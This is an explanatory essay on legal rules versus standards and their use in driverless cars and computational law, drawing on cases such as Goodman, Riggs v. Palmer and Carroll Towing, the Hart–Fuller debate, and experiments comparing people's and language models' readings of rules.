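The lawmaker could also fine anyone who crosses. The fine gives the driver a selfish reason to wait, but if the driver crosses anyway, the state punishes her for doing what the lawmaker would have wanted from the passenger seat. Or the lawmaker could add an exception for clearly safe crossings, but then all hundred drivers would decide for themselves whether it applied, which is what the lawmaker was trying to prevent. Aquinas tried to compromise by advising the guards at the city gate to depart from the law only when the harm is obvious and there is no time to ask. Schauer accepted that the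 problem is real, and thought that an authority can be right to impose a rule on people who would sometimes be right to break it.

A driverless car changes the problem somewhat, because engineers can measure how good its judgement is. They can record every time the car's program classifies a crossing as safe and count how often it is wrong. If it is wrong once in ten million times, the lawmaker has much less reason to bind it as tightly as she binds human drivers. She could require the test and give wider permission to the cars that pass. But the company that builds the car faces the same choice as the lawmaker, because its engineers must decide months ahead whether to let the program depart from the lane rule, without seeing the road the car will be on.

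### Holmes and Cardozo at the railway crossing

Judges can also turn a standard into a rule. In a negligence case, the jury normally decides whether someone took reasonable care, but a court can declare that a certain act is always careless and take the question away from juries. Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended this in *The Common Law* (1881) for situations that judges had seen often enough to know the answer. Later, as a Supreme Court justice, he tried this approach on level crossings.

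Nathan Goodman was driving a truck east across a railway line in Ohio, in daylight, at a crossing he knew. He had been travelling at ten or twelve miles an hour and slowed to five or six about forty feet from the crossing. A building beside the track, 243 feet north of the crossing, hid the line from him until he was about twenty feet from the first rail. A train coming from the north at sixty miles an hour or more hit the truck and killed him. His widow sued the railway company, which argued that Goodman's own carelessness had caused his death. At the time, this was generally a complete defence if proved. The jury found for her and the appeal court upheld the verdict.

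Her lawyer argued that Goodman had been led into a trap. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report, he calculated that Goodman had about a second and a half to react, because the driver's seat was six feet behind the front of the truck and the engine overhung the rail by two and a half feet. He also objected that the company wanted judges to decide what was prudent for every driver "under any and all circumstances", and said no such fixed standard existed.

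In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Goodman's widow, and Holmes set a rule for drivers crossing railway tracks. He wrote that a man who goes onto a track knows that a train will kill him if it arrives before he is clear, so he must stop for the train. If he cannot otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near, he must stop and get out of his vehicle, although stopping and looking will usually be enough. A driver who relies on not hearing a train does so at his own risk. Holmes admitted that courts generally left questions of care to the jury, but held that when the standard of conduct is clear, courts should lay it down "once for all".

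A few years later, John Pokora drove up to a four-track crossing in Springfield, Illinois. He stopped and looked north, but box cars on the first track blocked his view. He listened, heard no bell or whistle, and kept listening as he drove across the first track. A passenger train on the second track hit him. He survived and sued. The trial judge ruled against him without letting the jury decide, because he had not got out to look, and the appeal court upheld the ruling, relying on *Goodman*.

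In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Benjamin Cardozo, who had taken Holmes's seat, wrote in the opinion that drivers hardly ever get out at a crossing and that doing so is often useless. A train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so it can appear while the driver is walking back to his truck and hit him once he has driven onto the track. He might do better to keep going with his eyes and ears open. Pokora also had no good place to leave the truck. The box cars might have rolled into it on the first track, and if he had left it near the kerb, he would have had to walk so far that whatever he saw would be out of date when he got back.

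Cardozo did not dispute the result in *Goodman*. By his account, Goodman had eighteen feet in which the train was plainly visible and failed to look, so the remark about getting out was unnecessary to the decision. Cardozo thought that courts may sometimes declare standards of prudent conduct, but should base them on what people actually do. They should be especially careful where no such experience exists, and should not apply tests made for ordinary situations to extraordinary ones. He therefore limited *Goodman* and left a jury to decide whether Pokora had taken enough care. Ballotpedia's *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co* records a 9–0 vote. Five of the nine justices had been in the *Goodman* majority.

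By Kaplow's reasoning, level crossings are still a good subject for a rule, because drivers use them constantly. But Holmes skipped most of the work that a rule requires before it is written. He generalised from one accident, without finding out how far drivers can see at other crossings or how long it takes to climb down from a truck. American regulators later wrote a more modest rule. Drivers of passenger buses and of many trucks with dangerous loads must generally stop between fifteen and fifty feet from the rails, then look and listen, but they don't have to get out. Holmes's version would also be hard to apply to a driverless taxi, which may have nobody in it to get out, although its purpose, making sure that no train is coming, would still apply.

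American lawyers still disagree about how far courts should go in turning standards into rules. The Supreme Court sometimes forbids lower courts to do this with one of its standards. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, argues that it should do so only sparingly, because lower courts' attempts help it refine its own standards. Bernstein (2025), in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, objects that broad judge-made standards give lower courts so much discretion that their results are inconsistent. *Goodman* gives some support to Coenen. It caused confusion in the federal courts for seven years, and many state courts declined to follow it, but their decisions gave Cardozo actual crossings to reason from.

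### A command for every case

Legislators must write rules before they know the facts of each case. A machine that wrote a new rule for each set of facts might remove this problem. Casey and Niblett develop this idea in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (*Indiana Law Journal*, 2017). They predict that lawmakers will state a goal and that machines will translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called microdirectives, covering all possible scenarios. When someone faces a legal choice, the system will look up the right command and tell them. For example, a legislature might set a target for road safety, and a driver on a certain bend at dusk in light rain would see "43 km/h" on the dashboard.

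In Kaplow's terms, the driver gets a command that is as easy to follow as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard, and the legislature doesn't have to pay anyone to write millions of entries by hand. A perfect system would also close Alexander's gap, because the driver has no good reason to disobey a command that already fits her situation.

Others expect the same technology to have the opposite effect. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that computing power favours standards. Their chief disadvantage is that people can't be sure how a court will apply them, and this uncertainty shrinks as software gets better at finding and predicting legal decisions. Legislators could then leave the law vague and let it develop case by case. The two futures might feel much the same to the driver, since a screen would tell her what to do in both, but a microdirective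 is itself the law, while a court can reject a prediction about a standard.

Benjamin Alarie, a legal scholar and entrepreneur, took the idea furthest. In a 2016 article that Deakin and Markou quote, he argued that more data and better pattern recognition would lead this century to a "legal singularity", with a legal system beyond any one person's complete understanding. He and Abdi Aidid developed the argument in a 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*. Markou (2026) sets out their case in a Cambridge working paper, *Engineered Autopoiesis*, before attacking it. Alarie and Aidid expect the law to become "functionally complete", so that practically any legal question would have an immediate and just answer. They see uncertainty as a major source of injustice, because rich people can exploit it and poor people can't afford the advice they need to cope with it. As evidence that the project is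 feasible, they offer their own models of the American economic substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to transactions with no real purpose besides saving tax. The models predict outcomes with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

That result is impressive for tax advice, where a client who knows the odds can decide whether to take the risk. It would be very poor for a car, which might apply a legal test thousands of times a day. It also measures agreement with what courts did in disputes that resembled earlier ones. Markou objects that courts also extend old concepts to new kinds of facts, and sometimes break with precedent while applying it. He accepts that machine learning can plausibly model how courts correct past errors, but argues that this does not give a model the ability to do these other things. He quotes a related point from another scholar, Binns, that a single new precedent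 can overrule the old ones for every later case, while one new data point may hardly change a trained model.

Some critics say that legal reasoning has a quality no computer can capture. Aidid and Alarie reply that computational law uses the same ingredients as any lawyer, established rules and established facts. Robert F. Weber, a law professor, fears that the singularity would undermine predictable law that treats everyone alike. Aidid and Alarie respond that ordinary people cannot predict the law now, and that the law already varies with the person, for example by setting different standards of care.

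Markou says that neither answer meets his argument, which he takes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In Luhmann's theory, law is "autopoietic", or self-producing, because lawyers and judges continually make new law out of earlier legal decisions. This takes time. Someone breaks a norm, a court upholds the norm anyway, and later parties can appeal or argue that it should change. A system that updates its commands continuously would treat a breach as one more piece of data. Markou calls the delays "structured friction" and considers them essential, so he concludes that the legal singularity would not be law, however well it worked.

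A reader who doesn't accept Luhmann's theory can reject that conclusion, and the friction may not help a litigant who has waited three years for a hearing. Markou's claim that discretion would move rather than disappear is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the theory. Somebody would still choose which facts the system measures, which past cases it learns from, where its thresholds lie and how it handles exceptions, and an ordinary citizen would find those choices harder to challenge than a judge's ruling. Casey and Niblett's scheme has this problem from the start. Before a machine can turn a road safety goal into "43 km/h", someone has to specify how many minutes of delay are worth one injury, which legislators don't have to agree on when they write "reasonable care".

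The promise to close Alexander's gap also depends on the system having at least as much information as the person or machine on the spot. Suppose a central system orders a car to stay behind a solid line because its records show ordinary traffic, while the car's camera shows that the vehicle in front is on fire. The order was right given the system's records, which did not include the fire.

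## Open texture and exceptions

A legal text can fail to settle a case properly in at least four ways, and a programmer would have to deal with each differently. Lawyers often call the text vague in all of them, but a clear rule can also fail. For example, an order to stay behind a solid line is clear, but it is wrong when the vehicle in front is on fire.

### Four ways a text can fail

A text is ambiguous when its words have more than one meaning. The American constitution of 1787 guarantees every state a "Republican Form of Government", which few readers would mistake for a reference to the Republican Party. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) lists words such as "speech", "trespass" and "contract" that have both an everyday meaning and a different legal one. Somebody has to choose the meaning before a programmer can write the code. The ambiguity then causes no more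 trouble, as long as the courts choose the same meaning.

A word is vague when it has clear cases but no clear boundary. If the law tells drivers to put their lights on after dark, they know what to do at noon and at midnight but may disagree about dusk. Drafters can foresee this problem, and they or the programmer can solve it with a number, such as half an hour after sunset. Some legal phrases have no clear cases, like the "reasonable and prudent" driving that Montana once required in place of a numerical speed limit. The state's supreme court struck down that requirement in 1998, in the case of a man ticketed for driving at 85 mph. A programmer can put a number on such a phrase too, but without clear cases to guide the choice.

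The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used "open texture" to mean that even a precise word can become uncertain when something happens that nobody foresaw. Many law professors, to Schauer's annoyance, treat the term as a synonym for vagueness. Waismann's contemporary J. L. Austin imagined a bird that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. We would not know what to call it, or whether a statute protecting goldfinches covered it. The word "driver" has become uncertain in the same way. For most of the last century a car moving through traffic had a driver, and legislators had no reason to wonder who it was, but the officers in San Bruno who stopped an empty Waymo car did. To cope with open texture, a program would have to recognise that a case is unlike anything its authors had in mind. A program that only applied a list of tests for goldfinches could not do this, because the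 exploding bird passes them all.

Finally, a rule is defeasible when it holds by default but gives way to exceptions, not all of which anyone can list in advance. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), a Kentucky sheriff had arrested a mail carrier wanted for murder and was charged under a statute against wilfully obstructing the mail. He had obstructed it intentionally, and the statute contained no exception for such an arrest, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not apply to him. Schauer calls this "legal open texture" because the statute's words were clear and the problem was the result they required. The burning vehicle is a similar case. A program for defeasible rules has to treat its conclusions as provisional, and logicians have designed systems that do so, but someone still has to write each exception.

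### No vehicles in the park

The most famous argument about these problems concerns an imaginary rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Hart introduced it in 1958 in answer to the American legal realists, who had drawn attention to how much choice judges have, a point he agreed was important. He wrote that the rule plainly excludes a car, but that it is doubtful whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words have a core of settled meaning, without which people could not communicate, and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases.

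Logic alone cannot settle cases in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a rule's words apply. If roller skates are vehicles, a judge can deduce that a ban on vehicles in a park forbids them, but the rule doesn't specify whether they are, so the judge has to decide. Hart granted that deciding such cases well depends on some idea of what the law ought to be, but he wanted to limit that concession to the penumbra. If a judge can exclude a car without asking what the law ought to be, then at least some law can be identified without moral judgement, as legal positivism requires.

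Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took the example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether a federal statute on stolen vehicles covered an aeroplane. Holmes held that it did not, because in everyday speech "vehicle" suggests something that moves on land.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that the core works as Hart described. He accepted that a noisy car is an easy case, but argued that it is easy because the car would have to stay out whether the rule was meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there. We consult the purpose so quickly that we don't notice. He then asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and neighbours who thought it an eyesore invoked the rule against vehicles.

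Fuller's other example is a statute that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law. He suggested that "sleep" in this statute might mean something like spreading oneself out on a bench or floor to spend the night.

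### Which points survive

Writing fifty years later, Schauer rejects Fuller's charge that Hart's theory depends on the meaning of single words, since Hart could have used a whole sentence, such as the one about obstructing the mail. He also rejects the idea that words get their meaning only from the particular occasion, because we can understand sentences we have never seen before. Schauer reports that he can follow much more of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, than of a French provision on freedom of expression, a subject he knows well.

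Fuller's own example depends on words having a general meaning. The truck is a problem for the rule against vehicles because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. One could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, so Schauer prefers the railway station example. The passenger was asleep by any ordinary use of the word, but fining him would be silly.

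Fuller's remaining point is that a rule's clear words sometimes lead to a bad result, and somebody then has to decide whether to follow them. Fuller thought that judges should always look for the reasonable result. Hart came close to agreeing in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he suggested that every legal rule ends with an "unless" that nobody can complete in advance. Schauer thinks Hart was mistaken and had generalised from common-law judges, who change their own rules when the results are poor. A legal system that does not trust its judges to make such changes can accept the bad results instead. Under this approach, called formalism, judges decide by the legal materials alone, whether or not the outcome is just.

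American courts have sometimes departed from a statute's words and sometimes applied them literally. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), the Supreme Court let a church bring in a pastor from abroad despite a statute against paying the passage of foreign labour. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a statute required holders of mining claims to file papers "prior to December 31". The Lockes filed on 31 December and lost, although they had a good argument that Congress meant to include the last day of the year. Schauer adds that British courts are generally more formal than American ones. A program that applied only the words would therefore imitate some courts much better than others, and its designers could not use any theory of language to decide which courts to imitate.

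In 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system could define the core of a rule by its purpose instead of its words. By then he and Fuller disagreed mainly about whether a legal system must do this. Schauer also points out that a driver who arrives at the park for a family picnic, sees the sign and turns round never appears in a law report.

### How people weigh text against purpose

Hart and Fuller also seem to have disagreed about how much purpose in fact influences people who apply rules. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) tested this in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, using volunteers recruited through social media. In their first study, 272 people read that a restaurant owner had banned dogs after one had annoyed customers by running about and barking. They then judged whether various visitors broke the rule. Almost everyone thought that a badly behaved dog did, and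 90 per cent thought the same of a quiet dog that could pass for a toy. The figure was 48 per cent for a guide dog, 27 per cent for a robot dog and 7 per cent for a goldfish.

The second study separated a rule's text from its purpose more carefully. Two hundred people, about half with legal training, judged cases under four rules on shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and phones in class. The table gives the estimated share of people who thought the rule had been broken, across all four rules. Its examples use the rule against shoes, which exists to keep the floor clean.

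| What the act violates | Example | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | Walking in with dirty boots | 93% |
| Text only | Walking in with brand-new shoes | 62% |
| Purpose only | Walking in with muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Neither | Walking in with clean bare feet | 4% |

Both text and purpose mattered, but text mattered more, and the result was much the same among people with legal training. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* reports a similar leaning among legal experts. In it, Kevin Tobia, a researcher in the field, suggests that a text may help people with different points of view to coordinate. Struchiner and colleagues found the pattern in every scenario except the park. Their harmless vehicle there was a toy car, which most people apparently didn't regard as a car, so Hart's own example became a borderline case.

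In a further study of 364 people, the preference for text appeared only among those who were asked whether the person in the story deserved moral blame as well as whether the rule had been broken. On a scale from 1 to 7, this group agreed more strongly that the rule had been broken when an act violated only the text (4.58) than when it violated only the purpose (3.45). Among people who were not asked about blame, the ratings were nearly the same (3.46 and 3.54). Struchiner and colleagues say that their results fit two explanations. People's idea of a rule may include its purpose, and the extra question may have made them set the moral part aside. Or their idea of a rule may be purely textual, and without a separate place to express their moral opinion, they let it affect their answer about the rule. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not check whether the violations of text and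 of purpose were equally serious, which makes the 62 and 22 per cent hard to compare exactly.

The time people have to decide also affects how they interpret rules. In a 2023 experiment by Brian Flanagan and colleagues, some people had to answer within four seconds and others had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. Breaking a rule's text raised the share who saw a violation by about 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the group that waited, while breaking its purpose raised it by about 39 and 24 points respectively. People who have time to reflect on a driver's decision may therefore read the rule more literally than they would have while driving.

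### Giving the same cases to language models

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) put such cases to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to test whether the models understand rules or have merely memorised published experiments. They took four scenarios, including the park, and wrote matching versions that could not have been in any model's training data. In the new version of the restaurant story, for instance, a squawking parrot replaces a naughty monkey. They then compared the answers of 115 people with those of four models, each run 240 times.

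All four models responded to both text and purpose in the old and new stories. Both the people and the models gave slightly less weight to text in the new stories. The researchers had not expected this change in the people's answers, and the models are unlikely to have memorised it. In a later round with newer and cheaper models, the researchers varied the instructions and reversed the answer scale. The models' average answers still followed the human averages closely, with a median correlation of about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match.

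Other results are less reassuring. When the researchers told models that they had only four seconds to answer, or had to reflect for fifteen seconds, some of them changed their judgements, although the instruction did not affect how long they computed. Two of the newer models shifted in the same direction as people, and two did not. The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the typical spread of human answers to a single case was 1.16 points on the seven-point scale, against 0.57 for GPT-4o, even after the researchers adjusted its settings to increase variety. A model may therefore give nearly the same answer every time to a question that splits people evenly, such as the guide dog, and anyone who saw only its answers would not learn that the case was controversial.

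*Prompting from the bench* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the related task of asking language models what the words of a legal text ordinarily mean, as some American judges and scholars have proposed. In controlled experiments, the models' answers were not robust and correlated at best moderately with people's answers to similar questions. The findings may differ from those of Nunes and colleagues partly because the stories Nunes and colleagues used state each rule's purpose and describe an act that clearly serves or defeats it, whereas a court often has to work out the purpose and may find several.

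Models also have interpretive biases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five models as judges on 56 rules and found that most favoured broad readings by default, though this varied by rule. All five read an instruction to "minimize existential risks for humanity" broadly, while most read one against offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly. A designer who wanted to correct for a model's bias would therefore have to measure it for each rule.

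### The murderer's inheritance

In these experiments, a rule's words conflict with its own purpose. Courts sometimes also weigh the words against a principle from outside the rule. In 1882, sixteen-year-old Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather Francis in New York. *The Letter Of The Law* recounts that Elmer knew he would inherit almost everything under his grandfather's will and feared the old man would change it. He went to prison for the murder, and the courts then had to decide whether he should also get the property.

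New York's statute on wills had no exception for murderers. The judges on both sides of *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) agreed that, read literally, it gave the property to the murderer, Elmer Palmer. Judge Gray, dissenting, would have followed the statute because he took the legislature's rules for altering or revoking a will to exclude any other way of doing so.

Judge Earl, for the majority, gave two reasons for refusing. First, he found it inconceivable that the legislators had intended their laws on the orderly transfer of property to benefit someone who killed to inherit sooner (*Riggs v. Palmer*, New York Courts). This is Aristotle's method of asking what the legislator would have said. Second, he held that "fundamental maxims of the common law" control the operation of all laws, and that one of them forbids people to profit from their own wrongs. For this second point he relied on a recent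 U.S. Supreme Court decision, which held that a person who insures someone's life and then murders them cannot collect the money (*Riggs v. Palmer*, Historical Society of the New York Courts).

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the case famous by using it against legal positivism, first in an article of 1967 and again in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). His argument runs roughly as follows:

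1. Positivists think that something is law because of social facts, such as a legislature having enacted it.
2. The judges in *Riggs* treated the principle about profiting from wrongs as law that bound them, and not as a personal preference.
3. The principle does not work like an enacted rule. A rule either applies or it doesn't, while a principle has a weight, which a judge has to compare with the weight of other considerations.
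4. No legislature enacted that weight, and no list of social facts determines it. Judges have to work it out by moral argument.
5. So some law depends on moral argument, and positivism is false.

A programmer could not simply add "nobody may profit from a wrong" to the code because, as Dworkin himself pointed out, the law often lets people profit from their wrongs. For example, someone who crosses a neighbour's land without permission for enough years may acquire a legal right to keep crossing it. In his view, the principle still stands in such cases but other considerations outweigh it, so they are not exceptions of the kind that qualify a rule.

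Positivists have replied in two ways. Inclusive positivists say that moral principles can be part of the law if a community's institutions have made them so. Hart had already observed in 1958 that Bentham and his followers accepted that a constitution can contain moral principles and that a court can have a legal duty to decide as it thinks just. On this view, the maxim in *Riggs* was law because judges had long treated it as law, which is a social fact. Exclusive positivists say that judges who use moral argument are not applying the law, even if using such argument is part of their job. In their view, the law gave Elmer the property, and the court used its power to change the law.

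The inclusive reply seems to me the more natural account of what Earl wrote, but it leaves Dworkin's fourth step mostly intact.

Gray could accept that the maxim existed and still dissent, as long as he thought it did not outweigh a clear statute. No earlier practice had settled whether it did. An exclusive positivist would answer that the law was therefore unsettled until the court decided. That position is consistent, though neither judge described himself as making new law.

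*Riggs* is also less typical than its fame suggests. Schauer notes that American courts have in numerous cases let people inherit although they were in some way responsible for the death. New York courts, however, have extended the principle. In *Matter of Edwards* (New York Courts, 2014), a man was criminally responsible for the death of his mother-in-law. Her estate had gone to his wife, who then died, so he stood to receive it as his wife's heir. New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) records that the court refused him. If a programmer had added the rule "a murderer may not inherit from the victim" after 1889, the program would have let him inherit, because he was inheriting from his wife.

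### What this means for computing the law

If Dworkin is right, computing the law also requires computing some morality, including how much each principle weighs against the others. Inclusive positivists have to accept the same conclusion for any legal system whose law incorporates moral principles, as American law does.

Whichever philosopher is right about the word "law", a machine that is supposed to reach the results courts reach needs some way to detect when applying the rules would produce an appalling result. Exclusive positivism looks more helpful to a programmer because it keeps moral argument out of the law. One could then program the law and refer everything else to a person, but the program would still have to detect when to do so. It would have had no basis for a referral in *Riggs*, where the will was valid and named Elmer, and none of the statute's exceptions applied. A judge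 noticed the difficulty only because the result was appalling.

Language models might supply part of it, since they respond to a rule's purpose as well as its text. The evidence so far doesn't show that they can, because the researchers told the models each rule's purpose and did not ask them to weigh the rule against principles from elsewhere in the law.

Legislators could also avoid the problem by instructing machines to follow the text and accepting the occasional bad result, as Schauer's formalist would. This may be sensible for a filing deadline, where people like the Lockes can at least ask the legislature for relief, but a passenger stuck behind a burning vehicle has no time to do that.

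## Reasonableness, and how judges and lawyers give it content

Standards such as "reasonable care" can avoid some of these bad results, but somebody has to decide what was reasonable. Courts have had the most practice at this in negligence law, under which people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. A court compares what the defendant did with what an imagined careful person, called the "reasonable person," would have done in the same circumstances. Most negligence law is common law, which comes from court decisions rather than statutes.

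### A haystack on trial

In 1835 a man named Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages owned by his neighbour Vaughan. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned Menlove about his. When someone advised him to take the stack down, he said that "he would chance it". He opened a chimney through the hay, but the stack still caught fire, possibly because of the chimney. The fire spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

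Vaughan sued, and the judges who heard *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) had no earlier decision about a haystack to follow. An old principle required people to use their own property without injuring anyone else's, but it did not settle how much care a landowner had to take against a fire that started by itself.

The lawyers began by choosing which facts to argue about. Vaughan's written claim alleged that the hay was likely to ignite, that Menlove knew this, and that he could have moved the stack. Menlove denied that the stack was dangerous, that he had known of any danger, and that he had been careless, so the trial was about those points. The court also heard that he had insured his stock, which may explain why he was willing to take the risk.

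The trial judge, Patteson, told the jury that Menlove had to use the reasonable caution of a prudent man, and the jury found for Vaughan. The jurors, not any legal text, supplied the conclusion that leaving this stack standing after these warnings was careless, and they did not have to give reasons. Modern American jurors get little more help. *Demystifying the Enigma* (2022), a law review article on the reasonable person, explains that judges tell them only to ask whether the defendant was less careful than a reasonably prudent person would have been. In England, judges now decide nearly all negligence cases without a jury.

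Menlove asked a panel of four judges for a new trial, which then worked much like an appeal. His lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. If he had, the lawyer said, he should not have to pay for the misfortune of lacking "the highest order of intelligence".

The precedents for this argument concerned bills of exchange, written orders to pay money that merchants passed from hand to hand. Courts had once asked whether someone who took a stolen bill had been as careful as a prudent man, but had begun to ask only whether he had been honest. Menlove's lawyer could even quote Patteson, who had remarked in one of these cases that he never could understand the prudent man test. Vaughan's lawyers relied on a case in which a man had burned weeds so close to his boundary that he set fire to his neighbours' wood,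 and had to pay for the damage.

The judges refused a new trial. Chief Justice Tindal compared Menlove with the weed burner, with a chemist who leaves substances lying around that ignite when combined, and with a man who borrows a horse. The borrower must pay for the horse if thieves take it because he left the stable door open, but not if he closed the door. A haystack is not much like a horse or a bill of exchange, so the judges had to decide which resemblance mattered. A computer that stored every precedent would still have needed a way to choose.

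Later landowners could learn from the judges' ruling that honesty was no defence, and that a man who ignores five weeks of warnings is likely to lose, but not how far from a fence to build a haystack. A lawyer advising the next farmer would have had to compare the farmer's stack with Menlove's and guess what a jury would think. Most negligence claims now settle before trial, so such guesses decide more of them than juries do.

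### Why the person is imaginary

Tindal thought that judging each defendant by his own best effort would leave "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all", since people's judgement varies as much as the length of their feet. Menlove's lawyer had argued that the prudent man test was also too vague. Tindal answered that juries had always managed to apply it, appealing to experience rather than defining the test.

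Better reasons support his conclusion. Under Menlove's test, a court would have to find out how intelligent the defendant was and what he really believed, and every careless defendant would have a motive to seem stupid. The test would also be unfair to neighbours, who can't choose how intelligent the person next door is. Holmes argues in *The Common Law* that if someone is born hasty and awkward, his accidents hurt other people as much as deliberate neglect would, so they require him to meet their standard at his own risk.

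The drawback is that a court may condemn someone who could not have done any better. In 1971 England's Court of Appeal held a woman on her third driving lesson to the standard of a competent, qualified driver. A friend would have forgiven her more easily. Courts make some allowances, such as comparing a child with a careful child of the same age and a blind person with a careful blind person, but none for ordinary clumsiness or poor judgement. Menlove might have lost even under his own test. One of the four judges took his remark about chancing it to mean he was thinking of his insurance.

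The usual definition of negligence comes from Baron Alderson's judgment in *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856). He defined it as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, guided by the considerations that ordinarily regulate human affairs, or doing what such a man would not do. An exceptionally severe frost had damaged a fireplug on a water main, and the escaping water flooded Blyth's house. The plug had worked for twenty-five years. A jury found the company negligent, but the court reversed the verdict because a reasonable man prepares for the weather of ordinary years. The standard therefore also protects some defendants, since it requires them to be careful but not to foresee everything.

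An external standard is also easier to apply to a machine. Under Menlove's test, a court would have to decide whether a driverless car had honestly done its best, and it is hard to see what evidence could show this. A court that compares the car's conduct with someone else's can ignore that question, although somebody must still choose the comparison. British legislation on driverless cars uses a "careful and competent" human driver as the standard.

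### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, proposed a way to determine which precautions a reasonable person takes.

The case began in New York harbour in January 1944. Workers from a tug carelessly adjusted the ropes of several barges, and six of the barges drifted off together. One of them, the Anna C, struck a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee, who looked after it, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended, and so should bear part of the loss.

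Hand reviewed more than a dozen earlier decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule. In one, his court had blamed a bargee who went ashore for breakfast, and in another it had excused one who left from nine in the morning until half past one. He explained the variety by saying that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

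*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a $50 precaution would prevent an accident that has a probability of 0.001 and would cause $100,000 of damage. The expected loss, *P* × *L*, is 0.001 × $100,000 = $100. This is more than $50, so the owner should take the precaution.

The example assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it only halved the probability, it would reduce the expected loss by $50, which is no more than it costs, so the formula would not require it. Economists therefore compare the cost of a precaution with the reduction in expected loss. The answer then depends on which precautions the lawyers propose, since a cheaper one might pass the test when an expensive one fails.

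If the accident would kill someone instead of damaging property, *L* no longer has a market price. With the same $50 precaution and the same probability of 0.001, the formula requires the precaution if preventing a death is worth more than $50,000, which hardly anyone would deny. If the probability is one in 200,000, though, preventing a death has to be worth more than $10 million. The American transport department used a value of about $13 million in 2023, which would make the precaution compulsory, while its British counterpart uses a little over £2 million, which would not. Both figures rest largely on studies of what people will give up to avoid small risks to themselves.

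Better accident statistics would not show which department is right, because choosing a value for *L* also requires moral premises about how much money some people must save to justify a risk of death to others, and whether all deaths count equally. If *L* were instead set at the damages a court would award, a driver would owe less care outside a retirement home than outside a bank, because those damages often depend on the income that the dead person would have provided for a family.

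In 1973 Ford made a calculation of this kind for American regulators, about a change that would reduce fires after cars rolled over. The change would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137.5 million for 12.5 million vehicles. Ford estimated that it would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns, at $67,000 each, and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, at $700 each. These benefits came to $49.5 million, so on Ford's figures the change was not worth making. Ford had taken its value for a death from the government's own road safety agency. If that value had been $690,000, the benefits would have slightly exceeded the cost.

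### Objections to the formula

Courts seldom calculate in this way, and Hand put no figures into the formula even in the case that made it famous. He mentioned the crowded harbour, the short January days, the wartime rush, and the bargee's need to go ashore sometimes, because the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away, and he found that this bargee had made up his excuse. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, and thought that local custom might settle it.

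Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand acknowledged that nobody ever has the statistics to estimate the probability, and that the size of the injury is just as hard to estimate. He thought the formula was useful mainly for drawing attention to whichever factor decides the case. This modest claim is fair, because in *Carroll Towing* the formula explains why the breakfast case and the half-past-one case could both be right, though nobody could have used it to compute either result.

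Others, including the philosopher Arthur Ripstein and the legal theorist Ernest Weinrib, object to the comparison itself because they think we owe care to other people as a matter of right. The formula weighs the driver's burden, *B*, against the pedestrian's risk as if both fell on the same person, so it allows a surgeon whose time is valuable to drive past a school faster than someone with little to do. On the rights view, what the driver gains by going faster is no reason to expose the pedestrian to more danger.

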